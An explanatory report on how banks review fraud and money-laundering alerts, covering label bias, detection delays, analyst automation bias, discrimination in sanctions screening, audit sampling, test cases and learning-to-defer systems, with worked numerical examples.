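Selective labels can make a blind spot permanent. If a type of fraud scores low and its victims are slow to notice, the bank records most of these payments as honest. The next model learns from those records and gives similar payments low scores again.

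The training data for OCBC's money-mule model, a money-laundering application, show how many labels can rest on assumption. Zhang and colleagues started with 1,680 customers recorded as mules and 496 whom analysts had cleared. They then added unlabelled customers as non-mules until there were five non-mules for every mule. At that ratio, about 7,900 of the 8,400 non-mules, or 94%, would be people no analyst had cleared. Nearly all were probably innocent, because mules are rare. But the model learned to treat any undetected mule among them as innocent too, a weakness Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

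In the bank's test, one in five mules scored below the threshold. The test left out customers whom nobody had reviewed, so it can't show how many of them were mules. There were few labelled cases at lower scores, with no more than eight in some score ranges.

Delays in detecting fraud also distort the data used to train models. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) measured how long a real card-fraud system took to block a card after its first fraudulent payment. The system blocked only 1% of these cards within an hour and 30% within a day. Most of the blocks came within a week to ten days, and cardholders sometimes reported frauds weeks after the payment. If a bank trained a model today on yesterday's payments, the data would therefore wrongly label about 70% of the newly compromised cards as legitimate.

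If the bank waits two weeks, most of the labels will be right, but the model will not have been trained on tricks that fraudsters have invented since. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a compromise that combines two models, one trained on older payments whose outcomes have arrived and the other on alerts that analysts have recently investigated. The recent verdicts help the system keep up with new fraud, but they cover only the small, fixed number of payments it flags each day and include any mistakes the analysts made.

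A bank can never determine from older data alone how many errors it is making now. Deng (2026) proves this in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* by comparing two hypothetical cases. All the payments that the bank automatically approved today are honest in the first case and fraudulent in the second. No outcomes have arrived yet, so the bank's records are identical in both cases. Any calculation from those records gives the same answer in both, so it must be badly wrong in at least one.

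Neither world is realistic, but the argument also works for smaller differences. To say anything about today's error rate, the bank has to assume a limit on how fast the rate can change. Deng's condition amounts to:

current error rate ≤ past error rate + *L* × average age of the evidence

*L* is the fastest daily rise in the error rate that the bank considers possible. Suppose the bank checks a random sample of automatically approved payments and finds that 0.1% were fraudulent. The evidence is 20 days old on average, and the bank sets *L* at 0.01 percentage points a day. Ignoring sampling error, today's rate could be as high as 0.3%. The bank can't estimate *L* from the scores, because fraud can increase among low-scoring payments without changing the scores.

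Deng also measures errors by value, which can give a very different error rate. If a bank approves 999 honest payments of €50 and one fraudulent payment of €20,000, fraud makes up 0.1% of the payments but 29% of the money.

Money-laundering alerts produce the fewest known outcomes. Gerlings and Constantiou cite estimates that about 5% of investigated alerts lead to a report to the authorities, and that law enforcement investigates about 10% of those reports. Out of 1,000 alerts, that would leave 50 reports and five investigations. Banks rarely learn how the investigations end. They can train a model on whether staff filed a report, but it will predict what analysts find suspicious, which may differ from what is criminal.

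### How verdicts distort the yield

Yield, the share of reviewed alerts that analysts confirm as fraud, depends on the analysts as well as on the alerts. Let *p* be the true precision of the alerts, meaning the share that really are fraud. Let *s* be the chance that an analyst confirms a real fraud, and *f* the chance that she wrongly confirms a false alert. A randomly chosen alert is fraud with probability *p*, and she then confirms it with probability *s*. It is false with probability 1 − *p*, and she then confirms it with probability *f*. Adding the two gives:

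yield = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose 70% of a bank's alerts are fraud. Its analysts tend to follow the score, so they confirm 98% of the real frauds but also 50% of the false alerts. Out of 1,000 alerts, they confirm 686 of the 700 frauds and 150 of the 300 false alerts. The yield, or share of alerts confirmed, is 836 in 1,000, about 84%, although the precision is 70%.

If the same analysts had checked each case properly and wrongly confirmed only 5% of the false alerts, the yield would have been 70%. A bank's yield can therefore rise by 14 percentage points only because its analysts stop checking. Its managers might credit the model with the improvement, while the number of honest customers refused grows from 15 to 150.

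Solving the formula for *p* gives *p* = (yield − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). The table uses the same yield of 83.6% and keeps *s* at 98%.

| False alerts that analysts confirm (*f*) | True precision (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 85% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 49% |

A bank that knows only its yield can't tell which row applies to it. With *s* at 98% and *f* at 50%, for example, OCBC's yield of 89% would mean a precision of 81%. If *f* equals *s*, analysts confirm real and false alerts equally often, and the bank can't estimate precision from the yield.

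Analysts can misjudge many payments even when their yield matches the precision. In the larger experiment at the online retailer, analysts who saw the score had a yield of about 18%, close to the true fraud rate of 15%, but about 58% of the payments they refused were legitimate.

The errors can also grow from one model to the next. If the bank uses verdicts as labels, the 150 wrongly refused payments enter the training data as frauds. The next model gives higher scores to customers like those who made these payments, and analysts who follow the score confirm those alerts as well. The new model will look accurate in a test that treats the verdicts as correct.

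Evidence from outside the bank can reduce this circularity but not remove it. Suppose 60 of the 150 wrongly refused customers object and prove that their payments were honest. The corrected yield falls from 84% to 78%, still well above the precision of 70%. Disputes probably reveal missed frauds better than wrongful refusals, because victims want their money back, whereas a customer whose payment is refused can often pay another way.

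OCBC also used police seizure orders as labels. An order doesn't depend on the analyst's opinion of the score, so it can expose a money mule the analyst wrongly cleared. But an order is based on suspicion rather than proof, it may arrive late, and a customer without one may still be a mule. If the police act on the bank's report, the order isn't fully independent of the bank.

OCBC's model uses the number of police orders a customer has received as one of its inputs. That is reasonable if the number covers only earlier orders. If it included the order on which the label is based, the model would have the answer among its inputs and would look more accurate in tests than it is.

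### Checks that share the same evidence

A review adds less protection than it seems to if the analyst relies on the same facts as the model. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 honest payments. The model wrongly flags 100 of them, and an analyst who looked at all 10,000 would wrongly refuse 200, or 2%. If her mistakes were unrelated to the model's, she would refuse 2% of the 100 flagged payments, or two.

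But suppose 100 of the honest payments come from people who have just bought a phone and are paying a new builder. The model flags 90 of these, and the analyst, who sees the same facts, would refuse 60 of the 100. If their mistakes are otherwise unrelated, she refuses 60% of the 90, which is 54. The model and the analyst each make as many mistakes as before, but the number of wrongly refused customers rises from two to about 54.

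The model and the reviewer can also miss the same frauds. If a fraudster operates the victim's own phone, the bank sees no new device, so the score is lower and the file looks normal to the reviewer. A written summary based only on the model's inputs, like those at OCBC, adds a third check with the same weakness.

Even calling the customer is not an independent check if the fraudster has already changed the phone number in the bank's records. The analyst needs an older number or another way to reach the customer that doesn't rely on the altered record.

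Later payments can also provide new evidence. A purchase abroad, for instance, looks less suspicious if the customer then keeps shopping in the same area. In the card data, over 90% of accounts had another payment within a day of the first fraud, and about 70% had at least three. Nguyen and colleagues trained a neural network to judge each payment using the payments before and after it. On a dataset of over 30 million real transactions, it detected fraud better than a similar network limited to earlier payments. A second check a day later can't stop the first payment, but it can find compromised cards that the first check missed.

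### Faults spread across many cases

Customers' buying habits and fraudsters' methods change, so a model that nobody updates can become useless, according to the survey *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020). These changes are called drift, and an analyst can hardly notice them in a single file. Suppose a new scam typically scores 0.40, below the bank's threshold of 0.60, and grows from ten payments a day to 100. The queue doesn't get longer, the alerts look the same and the yield doesn't change. The first sign may be a rise in customers' reports several weeks later.

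Fraudsters who know a bank's limit, such as €3,000 for payments to new payees, can stay just below it and avoid an alert. This may still show up in the payment totals. Suppose the bank normally handles 1,000 payments a month between €2,900 and €3,000, and 950 between €3,000 and €3,100. If the number just below the limit rises to 1,400 while the number just above it stays the same, something has probably changed, though some of the extra payments may come from honest customers who want to avoid a delay.

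A threshold on a model's score is harder for fraudsters to find than a fixed amount, but a gang with many accounts can test which payments go through. If the model doesn't keep learning after deployment, as at the banks in the ECB's workshops, any gap they find stays open until staff change the model or add a rule.

### Unequal treatment

A bank can treat groups of customers unequally even if its analysts decide every case correctly. Suppose it holds two in every 1,000 honest payments by customers with Dutch names and 20 in every 1,000 by customers with Arabic names, and analysts release all the held payments. The bank hasn't wrongly refused anybody, but customers with Arabic names have to wait, and perhaps answer questions, ten times as often.

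The Human Rights Board's *ING discriminates against two customers by blocking and verifying payments* (2024) summarises two findings by the Dutch human rights institute about screening for people under sanctions, which is separate from checks for fraud and money laundering. One customer had transferred €100 to his account at ING, a large Dutch bank, and mentioned his brother's Arabic-sounding surname in the description. ING blocked the payment and asked for the brother's full name, address and date of birth, then did the same with a later transfer. ING repeatedly asked the other customer for information about her husband, whose surname didn't sound Dutch.

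ING's software looked for partial matches with names on European sanctions lists, allowing for spelling mistakes. A bank employee then had to assess each match and decide whether to block the payment. Despite this human check, the Human Rights Board judged that the method was indirectly discriminatory, because it appeared neutral but affected people of non-Dutch origin more often. Most names on the lists don't sound Dutch, so customers with names that don't sound Dutch were bound to produce more matches.

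The main faults were the design of the screening and how ING dealt with customers, who couldn't get a proper explanation. Staff also made an individual error by asking about the same person more than once, against ING's policy.

In the commentary *Sanctiecontroles*, Dutch law professor Van Praag (2024) adds that ING couldn't produce figures on how many payments it had rightly stopped. The institute accepted that screening helps to enforce sanctions, but found that ING hadn't shown the harm was proportionate. Van Praag blames the Dutch authorities more than the bank, because their rules allow almost no missed matches. The institute's opinions aren't binding, and in an earlier case, in 2023, it reached the opposite conclusion.

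Complaints are a weak way to discover such patterns. In *Uitspraak 2023 0049 Bindend* (2023), the Dutch complaints body Kifid considered a complaint from customers who suspected that ethnic profiling was behind a fraud-prevention block, and ruled that this had not been established. Customers in that position do not know how often the bank blocks other people's accounts. At the time, the bank was still working on a way to inform account holders about a block.

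Many people who suspect discrimination may never complain. According to the Human Rights Board, 9% of people in the Netherlands suspected that a financial institution had discriminated against them in the previous two years, as did 32% of people with a non-western migration background. The Dutch markets regulator AFM reports in *Tegengaan van discriminatie door banken* (2026) that the groups concerned file few complaints and that there are few objective measures of discrimination.

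At the five banks the AFM examined, directors at first saw discrimination as a matter of individual behaviour. Only later did they recognise that it could be an unintended result of their own decisions and processes. A bank that sees discrimination only as individual behaviour might train its analysts to be fair but not change the rule that decides which alerts they review.

Changing the process can mean correcting specific assumptions. Dutch News (2025) reports that one Dutch bank apologised in 2025 and promised to improve its procedures, partly by asking fewer questions. The bank had overlooked customs such as the use of cash during religious holidays. An analyst can clear one customer who deposits holiday cash, but the alerts will return every year until somebody changes the rule.

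Unequal alert rates don't always prove unfair treatment. DNB explains that the law on money laundering requires banks to distinguish between customers and monitor higher-risk ones more strictly. OCBC left gender and ethnicity out of its model but included age, and the model flagged older people disproportionately. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older people may be more vulnerable to recruitment as mules. Another possibility is that past investigations focused on them. The bank can't settle the question with verdicts from analysts who follow the score, so it would need outside evidence for each age group.

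### Which errors a case review can catch

The table sets the errors that an analyst can find in a single alert beside those that need another kind of check.

| Type of failure | Can an analyst catch it in a single alert? | What else could catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The alert rests on a wrong fact about the customer | Often, by calling her | An objection from the customer |
| A fraud scores below the threshold | No | Customers' reports; checks of randomly chosen payments |
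| A payment is missing from the data feed | No | Counts of records sent, accepted and rejected, with a review of the rejections |
| The system wrongly refuses a payment | Only if the refusal reaches her | Checks of randomly chosen refusals |
| Outcomes arrive late | No | Waiting for outcomes and tracking how old the evidence is |
| Verdicts follow the score | No | Outside evidence; test cases with known answers |
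| The model and the analyst rely on the same misleading facts | Rarely | Evidence that the model didn't use |
| The model goes out of date | Rarely | Error rates over time, including among payments without alerts |
| Fraudsters stay just below a limit | No, because there is no alert | Counts of payments just above and below it |
| Some groups face more holds or refusals | Rarely | Rates of alerts, holds and wrong refusals for each group |

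## Ways to make the review more reliable

Banks can find plenty of advice on keeping reviewers alert, but few measured results. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, from June 2026, reports a survey of 230 US bank professionals in which 34% named automation bias as the greatest human risk to AI safety, the most common answer. The consultant Leigh Coney recommends in the article that banks plant errors, audit the ones reviewers miss, rotate reviews between teams and appoint a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for mistakes. The article gives no figures on whether these measures work. Better evidence comes from airports, laboratories and simulations, though none of these settings closely resembles a bank's alert queue.

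### A first judgement before the score

A bank can hide the score until the analyst has read the file and recorded a provisional verdict. She then sees the score and keeps or changes her verdict. The aim is to stop her from following a wrong score without looking at the evidence.

If analysts record a provisional verdict before they see the AI's score, the bank can see how the score affects their judgement. In a study of medical experts assessing tissue samples, researchers could tell how often an AI misled the experts only because each expert had also judged the samples without it. If analysts see the score from the start, a bank can't tell whether they followed it or reached the same answer independently.

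The evidence that this would improve fraud verdicts is indirect. The score helped the online retailer's analysts clear honest customers in the larger experiment, so hiding it permanently would probably be a mistake. An analyst might also treat her first judgement and the score as separate evidence when both are based on the same fact, such as a new phone. The retailer's analysts also took 28 seconds longer per payment without the score, which would add 13 hours of work a day for the 20 analysts in the earlier example, who together review 1,680 alerts a day. Asking for a first judgement on a random tenth of alerts would take much less time and still show how often the score changes verdicts.

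### A blind second review

A bank can send a random sample of reviewed alerts to another analyst, who sees neither the score nor the original verdict. Disagreements reveal careless or inconsistent verdicts, and a phone call can often settle who was right. Checking 5% of 1,680 alerts means 84 extra reviews, a full day's work for one analyst.

Two analysts who agree may both be wrong, since they read the same file. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites two studies of searches for rare objects. Adding a second searcher reduced the tendency to miss the objects in one study but not in the other. The paper also warns that the cost of a second searcher may be prohibitive.

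Amarasinghe and colleagues say that escalating an alert to a senior analyst, who often contacts the customer, is much more likely to produce the right decision but costs far more. The new evidence from the customer probably helps more than the second opinion.

### Random audits

Second reviews can't find frauds that never became alerts. A bank can look for these by checking a random sample of the payments its system approved and the alerts it closed automatically. Staff can phone the customer or wait to see whether she reports a fraud. Waiting works better for scams. The bank should also sample automatic refusals, and a call will often show whether those customers were honest.

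Deng gives a formula for the smallest useful sample when the audit finds no fraud at all:

*n* = ln *δ* / ln(1 − *α* + *ρ*)

Here *α* is the highest fraud rate the bank will accept among these payments, and *δ* is the risk it will take of wrongly concluding that the rate is below that limit. The allowance *ρ* covers any rise in the rate since the audits. With a limit of 0.1%, a 5% risk and no allowance, the bank needs 2,995 audits, or about 250 hours at five minutes each. An allowance of half the limit doubles the number to 5,990.

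Even auditing that many payments would reveal little about recall. In the earlier example of a million payments a day, 100 frauds go through without an alert, or about one in 10,000 unflagged payments. An audit of 2,995 unflagged payments would usually find none of them, and the bank could conclude only that it misses fewer than about 1,000 frauds a day, which is ten times the true number. It would learn more by sampling heavily just below the alert threshold, where missed frauds are more common. If it checks one in ten of those payments, each fraud it finds represents about ten frauds in that group.

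Audits can reduce the total number of reviews, because good results justify more automatic approvals. In Deng's simulation, which used public data on online purchases, staff had to review 27.0% of all purchases, including audits, when the audit rate was 5%. The total fell to 23.2% at a 10% audit rate, but rose to 37.6% at 30% because there were so many audits.

### Test cases in the queue

Airports regularly test the people who screen baggage. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who catch too few to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average detection rate of 88% at one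 European airport.

A bank could add confirmed past frauds to the alert queue as test cases. It could then measure how many frauds analysts catch, which it can't learn from ordinary verdicts. The test cases may also keep analysts attentive. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 32 students searched for rare letters among similar ones. They found 68.0% of the targets normally and 75.6% when the researchers added trials that always contained a target and told students afterwards where it was. False alarms did not increase significantly.

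The benefit depended on what the test trials contained. In another experiment, students looked for both T and O. When every test trial contained a T, they got better at finding T but not O. A bank that tests its analysts only with stolen-card payments might therefore not help them detect scams. The researchers attribute the benefit to students coming to expect more targets, so it may be smaller in a queue where 15% of alerts are already fraud.

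Test cases also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 test images, and 34% of the images looked technically wrong or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If test images look fake, screeners can learn to spot the fakes instead of the weapons. In banks, the phone call is a likely giveaway, because a test case has no real customer to ring. Unless a colleague plays the customer, the test covers only how well analysts read files.

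A useful set would include honest payments, so an analyst can't pass by refusing everything. It would also include frauds with low scores and honest payments with high ones, because those show whether the analyst catches the model's mistakes. Microsoft's phishing trial used a similar method.

### How many test cases a bank needs

Suppose an analyst catches 35 of 50 test frauds. Her estimated detection rate is 70%, but she may have been lucky or unlucky with the cases. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

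[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *r* = 0.70, *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 56% to 81%. A colleague who catches 40 of 50 has an interval of 67% to 89%, so the bank can't yet say she is better. The bank would need to test each of them on about 290 frauds to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 70% and 80%.

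Pass marks can also misjudge analysts by chance. If the bank retrains anyone who catches fewer than 38 of 50, an analyst with a true catch rate of 80% has a 19% chance of failing, and one with a true catch rate of 70% has a 22% chance of passing.

Measuring the whole team is much easier. The table shows how many test frauds are needed when the true rate is about 70%, and how long it would take to collect them if one in 50 queued cases were a test fraud. It assumes 20 analysts who each handle 84 cases a day.

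| Margin of error | Test frauds | Working days for the team | Working days for one analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 percentage points | 81 | 2 | 48 |
| ±5 percentage points | 323 | 10 | 192 |
| ±3 percentage points | 896 | 27 | 533 |

The tests would take the team just under three hours a day. A bank can measure its team's detection rate every two weeks, but needs most of a year to measure one analyst's rate to within five percentage points. If it wants separate rates for scams and account takeovers, it needs the full number of tests for each type of fraud.

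### Workload and rotation

Limiting alerts per shift is meant to reduce rushed and tired decisions, but it means reviewing fewer alerts. Suppose the team's 1,680 alerts contain 300 frauds and analysts catch 60% of them, or 180. If the bank cuts each analyst's load from 84 alerts to 60, it has to drop 480 alerts. If it drops the lowest-scoring ones and they contain 30 frauds, analysts have to catch 180 of the remaining 270, or 67%, to match the old result. That seems achievable with 40% more time per case, but a bank would have to test it.

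Banks need enough staff for their busiest periods, not just for an average day. In Deng's tests on European card payments, staff had to review 46% of payments on average, but all of them in the busiest 5% of periods. Zeimarani and colleagues simulated Brazilian payments and prevented most alerts from expiring just by moving analysts' hours to busy times. This may be the cheapest improvement available.

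Extra time doesn't guarantee a better search. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes several failed attempts to make people more thorough. Making them wait before answering didn't eliminate the tendency to miss rare targets, and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at didn't reduce it.

Rotation is meant to prevent the complacency that comes from checking the same system every day. Coney also suggests bringing in outside experts, who are less used to the system's output. But rotation can separate analysts from cases they know well. A scam victim who has spoken to the same analyst three times may have begun to trust her, and a replacement from the card team would have to start again. Rotating analysts between queues every few weeks, while letting them keep their open cases, would avoid some of this disruption.

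### Required outside evidence

Before closing certain alerts, analysts can be required to get at least one piece of evidence that the model didn't use, such as a call to an old phone number, an invoice or an answer from the payee's bank. This targets errors that analysts and models share because they rely on the same facts.

No trial seems to have tested this measure on bank alerts, so the case for it rests mainly on general reasoning about evidence. The bank would have to match the evidence to the type of fraud, because asking a customer whether she made a payment won't reveal that she was tricked into making it.

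At ten minutes a call, gathering outside evidence by phone for all 1,680 alerts would take 280 hours, which is twice the team's capacity. The bank could require calls only when the answer might change the decision and the payment can wait. It should also require similar effort to release or refuse those payments, or busy analysts will favour the easier decision.

### Sending each case to the right person

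Learning to defer is a method in which software decides whether the model or a particular analyst should handle each case. With no limit on analysts' time, it would simply choose the option with the lowest expected loss:

lowest of: *p* × *M*, (1 − *p*) × *F*, *R*₁, *R*₂, …

The first two terms are the costs of automatically releasing and blocking the payment, as before. *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on are the costs of a review by each analyst, calculated with the earlier formula. The software uses each analyst's past decisions to estimate how often she catches frauds and how often she wrongly refuses honest payments in cases like this one.

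Analysts have limited time, so the software has to assign a whole batch of cases at once. It minimises the total expected loss while giving each case to exactly one decision-maker and no analyst more cases than she can handle. In the next table, two invented analysts, Anna and Ben, can each take one more case.

| Expected loss | Anna | Ben | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment 1 | €20 | €30 | €60 |
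| Payment 2 | €10 | €50 | €70 |

Assigning the payments in order would give payment 1 to Anna, who is best at it, and payment 2 to Ben, for a total of €70. Swapping them reduces the total to €40.

In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) tested matching fraud cases to analysts, using 50 simulated analysts and synthetic applications for bank accounts. In a typical setting with a mixed team, the model alone had a loss of 918, counting each missed fraud as about 19 wrong refusals. Sending applications with middling scores to randomly chosen analysts cut the loss to 753, while matching cases to analysts cut it only to 780. The researchers suggest that the analysts' past decisions contained too few frauds to show which analysts were good at which cases. Matching did better when the analysts' errors followed simpler patterns. In one team biased against older applicants, the loss was 682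 with matching and 712 without it.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that improves the matching. It weights past cases by the cost of an error, then seeks the assignment most likely to produce right decisions. (The published formula minimises the chance of being right, which is evidently a misprint.) The researchers tested it with teams of nine simulated analysts and report that it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The table shows the cost per 100 alerts in two of the six settings, where a missed fraud costs 1 and a wrong refusal costs 0.057.

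| Who decides | Stricter alert threshold | Looser alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the system refuses every alert | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Model alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and model, at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Analysts and model, with an earlier matching method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Analysts and model, matched by DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

These results can't show that real analysts improve on a model, because the researchers designed the simulated analysts to do better on average than refusing every alert. They also required the model and each analyst to take roughly a tenth of the cases, so the test doesn't show how much a bank should automate.

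DeCCaF learned from about 2,900 decisions per simulated analyst, which a real analyst handling 84 alerts a day would make in seven weeks. But the simulation gave the correct answer for every case. A bank often doesn't know whether a payment it refused was fraudulent, so it would need test cases and audits before it could reliably match cases to analysts.

Newer work models the limits of human review more realistically. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) varies human accuracy with tiredness, which it simulates by making some of the human's answers wrong. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) includes the cost of each review and of the time cases wait for one. Zeimarani and colleagues point out that research on learning to defer has generally left out the deadline for deciding on an instant payment and the difficulty of getting the money back.

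### When to remove the person

If analysts add delay but no accuracy, customers would be better off without the review. The loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment added nothing to the AI's predictions, and Bono recommends that staff skip emails Microsoft's tool marks safe. In a bank, the best alerts to exempt from review are probably those that analysts judge using only the data the model already had, and those for payments so likely to be fraudulent that blocking them costs less than reviewing them.

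To find such cases, a bank can look at overrides, the verdicts that differ from what the model alone would have decided. An analyst's overrides can lose money even if she is right more than half the time. Suppose the model would block a €4,800 payment and the analyst releases it. If she is right, she saves the €40 cost of a false block, and if she is wrong, the bank loses €4,800. Such overrides save money only if she is right more than 4,800 / 4,840, or 99.2%, of the time. For a €60 purchase, the figure is 60%. If a false block costs €400, as it might for a house deposit, the 99.2% falls to 92%. When she instead refuses a €4,800 payment that the model would have released, and a false block costs €40, she needs to be right only 0.8% of the time.

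A fair way to test analysts against the best automatic rule is to divide similar alerts between them at random, then compare losses, wrongly refused transactions and delays once the outcomes are known. Sharma compared an AI agent's overrides with a simple threshold, and a bank can do the same with its staff's overrides.

Deng's method requires evidence before a bank automates anything. In one worked example, 6,643 earlier audits had found 85 frauds among low-scoring online purchases, or 1.3%. Allowing for chance raised the estimate to 1.9%, just under the 2% limit, so the method permitted automatic approval of 2,777 of one day's 3,267 purchases. Staff would have reviewed the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones. The fraud rate among the approved purchases turned out to be 1.5%. But the method relies on the bank's estimate of how fast fraud can change. In a stress test where that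 estimate was half the true rate, the method wrongly permitted automation up to 61% of the time.

One argument for keeping people in the review is accountability. A customer whose account is frozen needs somebody who can listen to her, explain the decision and reverse it, and some laws require this. But an employee who approves whatever the system recommends does little of this for her. Ryan Hildebrand of Bankwell Bank told American Banker that the danger is that managers outsource judgement for which they are accountable. A bank could instead automate the initial decision and spend the time it saves on appeals.

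A stronger argument for keeping staff review is that a model trained on old cases may miss a new kind of scam that an analyst recognises after two phone calls. Past averages can't measure how valuable it is to catch such scams. If the bank cut staff review, it would also lose people who know what fraud looks like, and it couldn't replace them quickly in a crisis.

Continuing to review a random sample partly addresses this concern. Suppose a new scam triggers ten alerts a day that a bank closes automatically, and analysts review a random 5% of all such alerts. They have a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the scam alerts on the first day and a 97% chance within a week. They still have to recognise the scam, and the sample won't help if the scam never triggers an alert.

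### What a bank should measure

Four measures together would show much more about a bank's review than its yield does.

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Verdicts that differ from the model's own decision, by score | Analysts may disagree often and still miss the model's errors |
| Accuracy of overrides | The share that were right, separately for releases and refusals | The outcomes of many refused payments are unknown |
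| Detection of test cases | Test frauds caught and honest test payments wrongly refused, by type of fraud | Easy or unrealistic cases make analysts look better |
| Time per case | All the time spent, including calls and escalations | A quick verdict may be careless, or the case may be clear |

When a bank measures how much time AI saves, it should include the time staff spend checking AI-written material. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker the hypothetical example of an AI that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then needs 11 hours to verify them. A bank that counted only the three minutes would report that AI had saved time when it had added time.

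Coney suggests also asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they check the AI's work. High confidence combined with low accuracy would be a sign of complacency.

Analysts can be compared fairly only if they handle similar cases. When a learning-to-defer system assigns alerts, the best analyst might get the hardest ones and end up with the worst record. Alves and colleagues therefore propose giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases and using those to judge performance.
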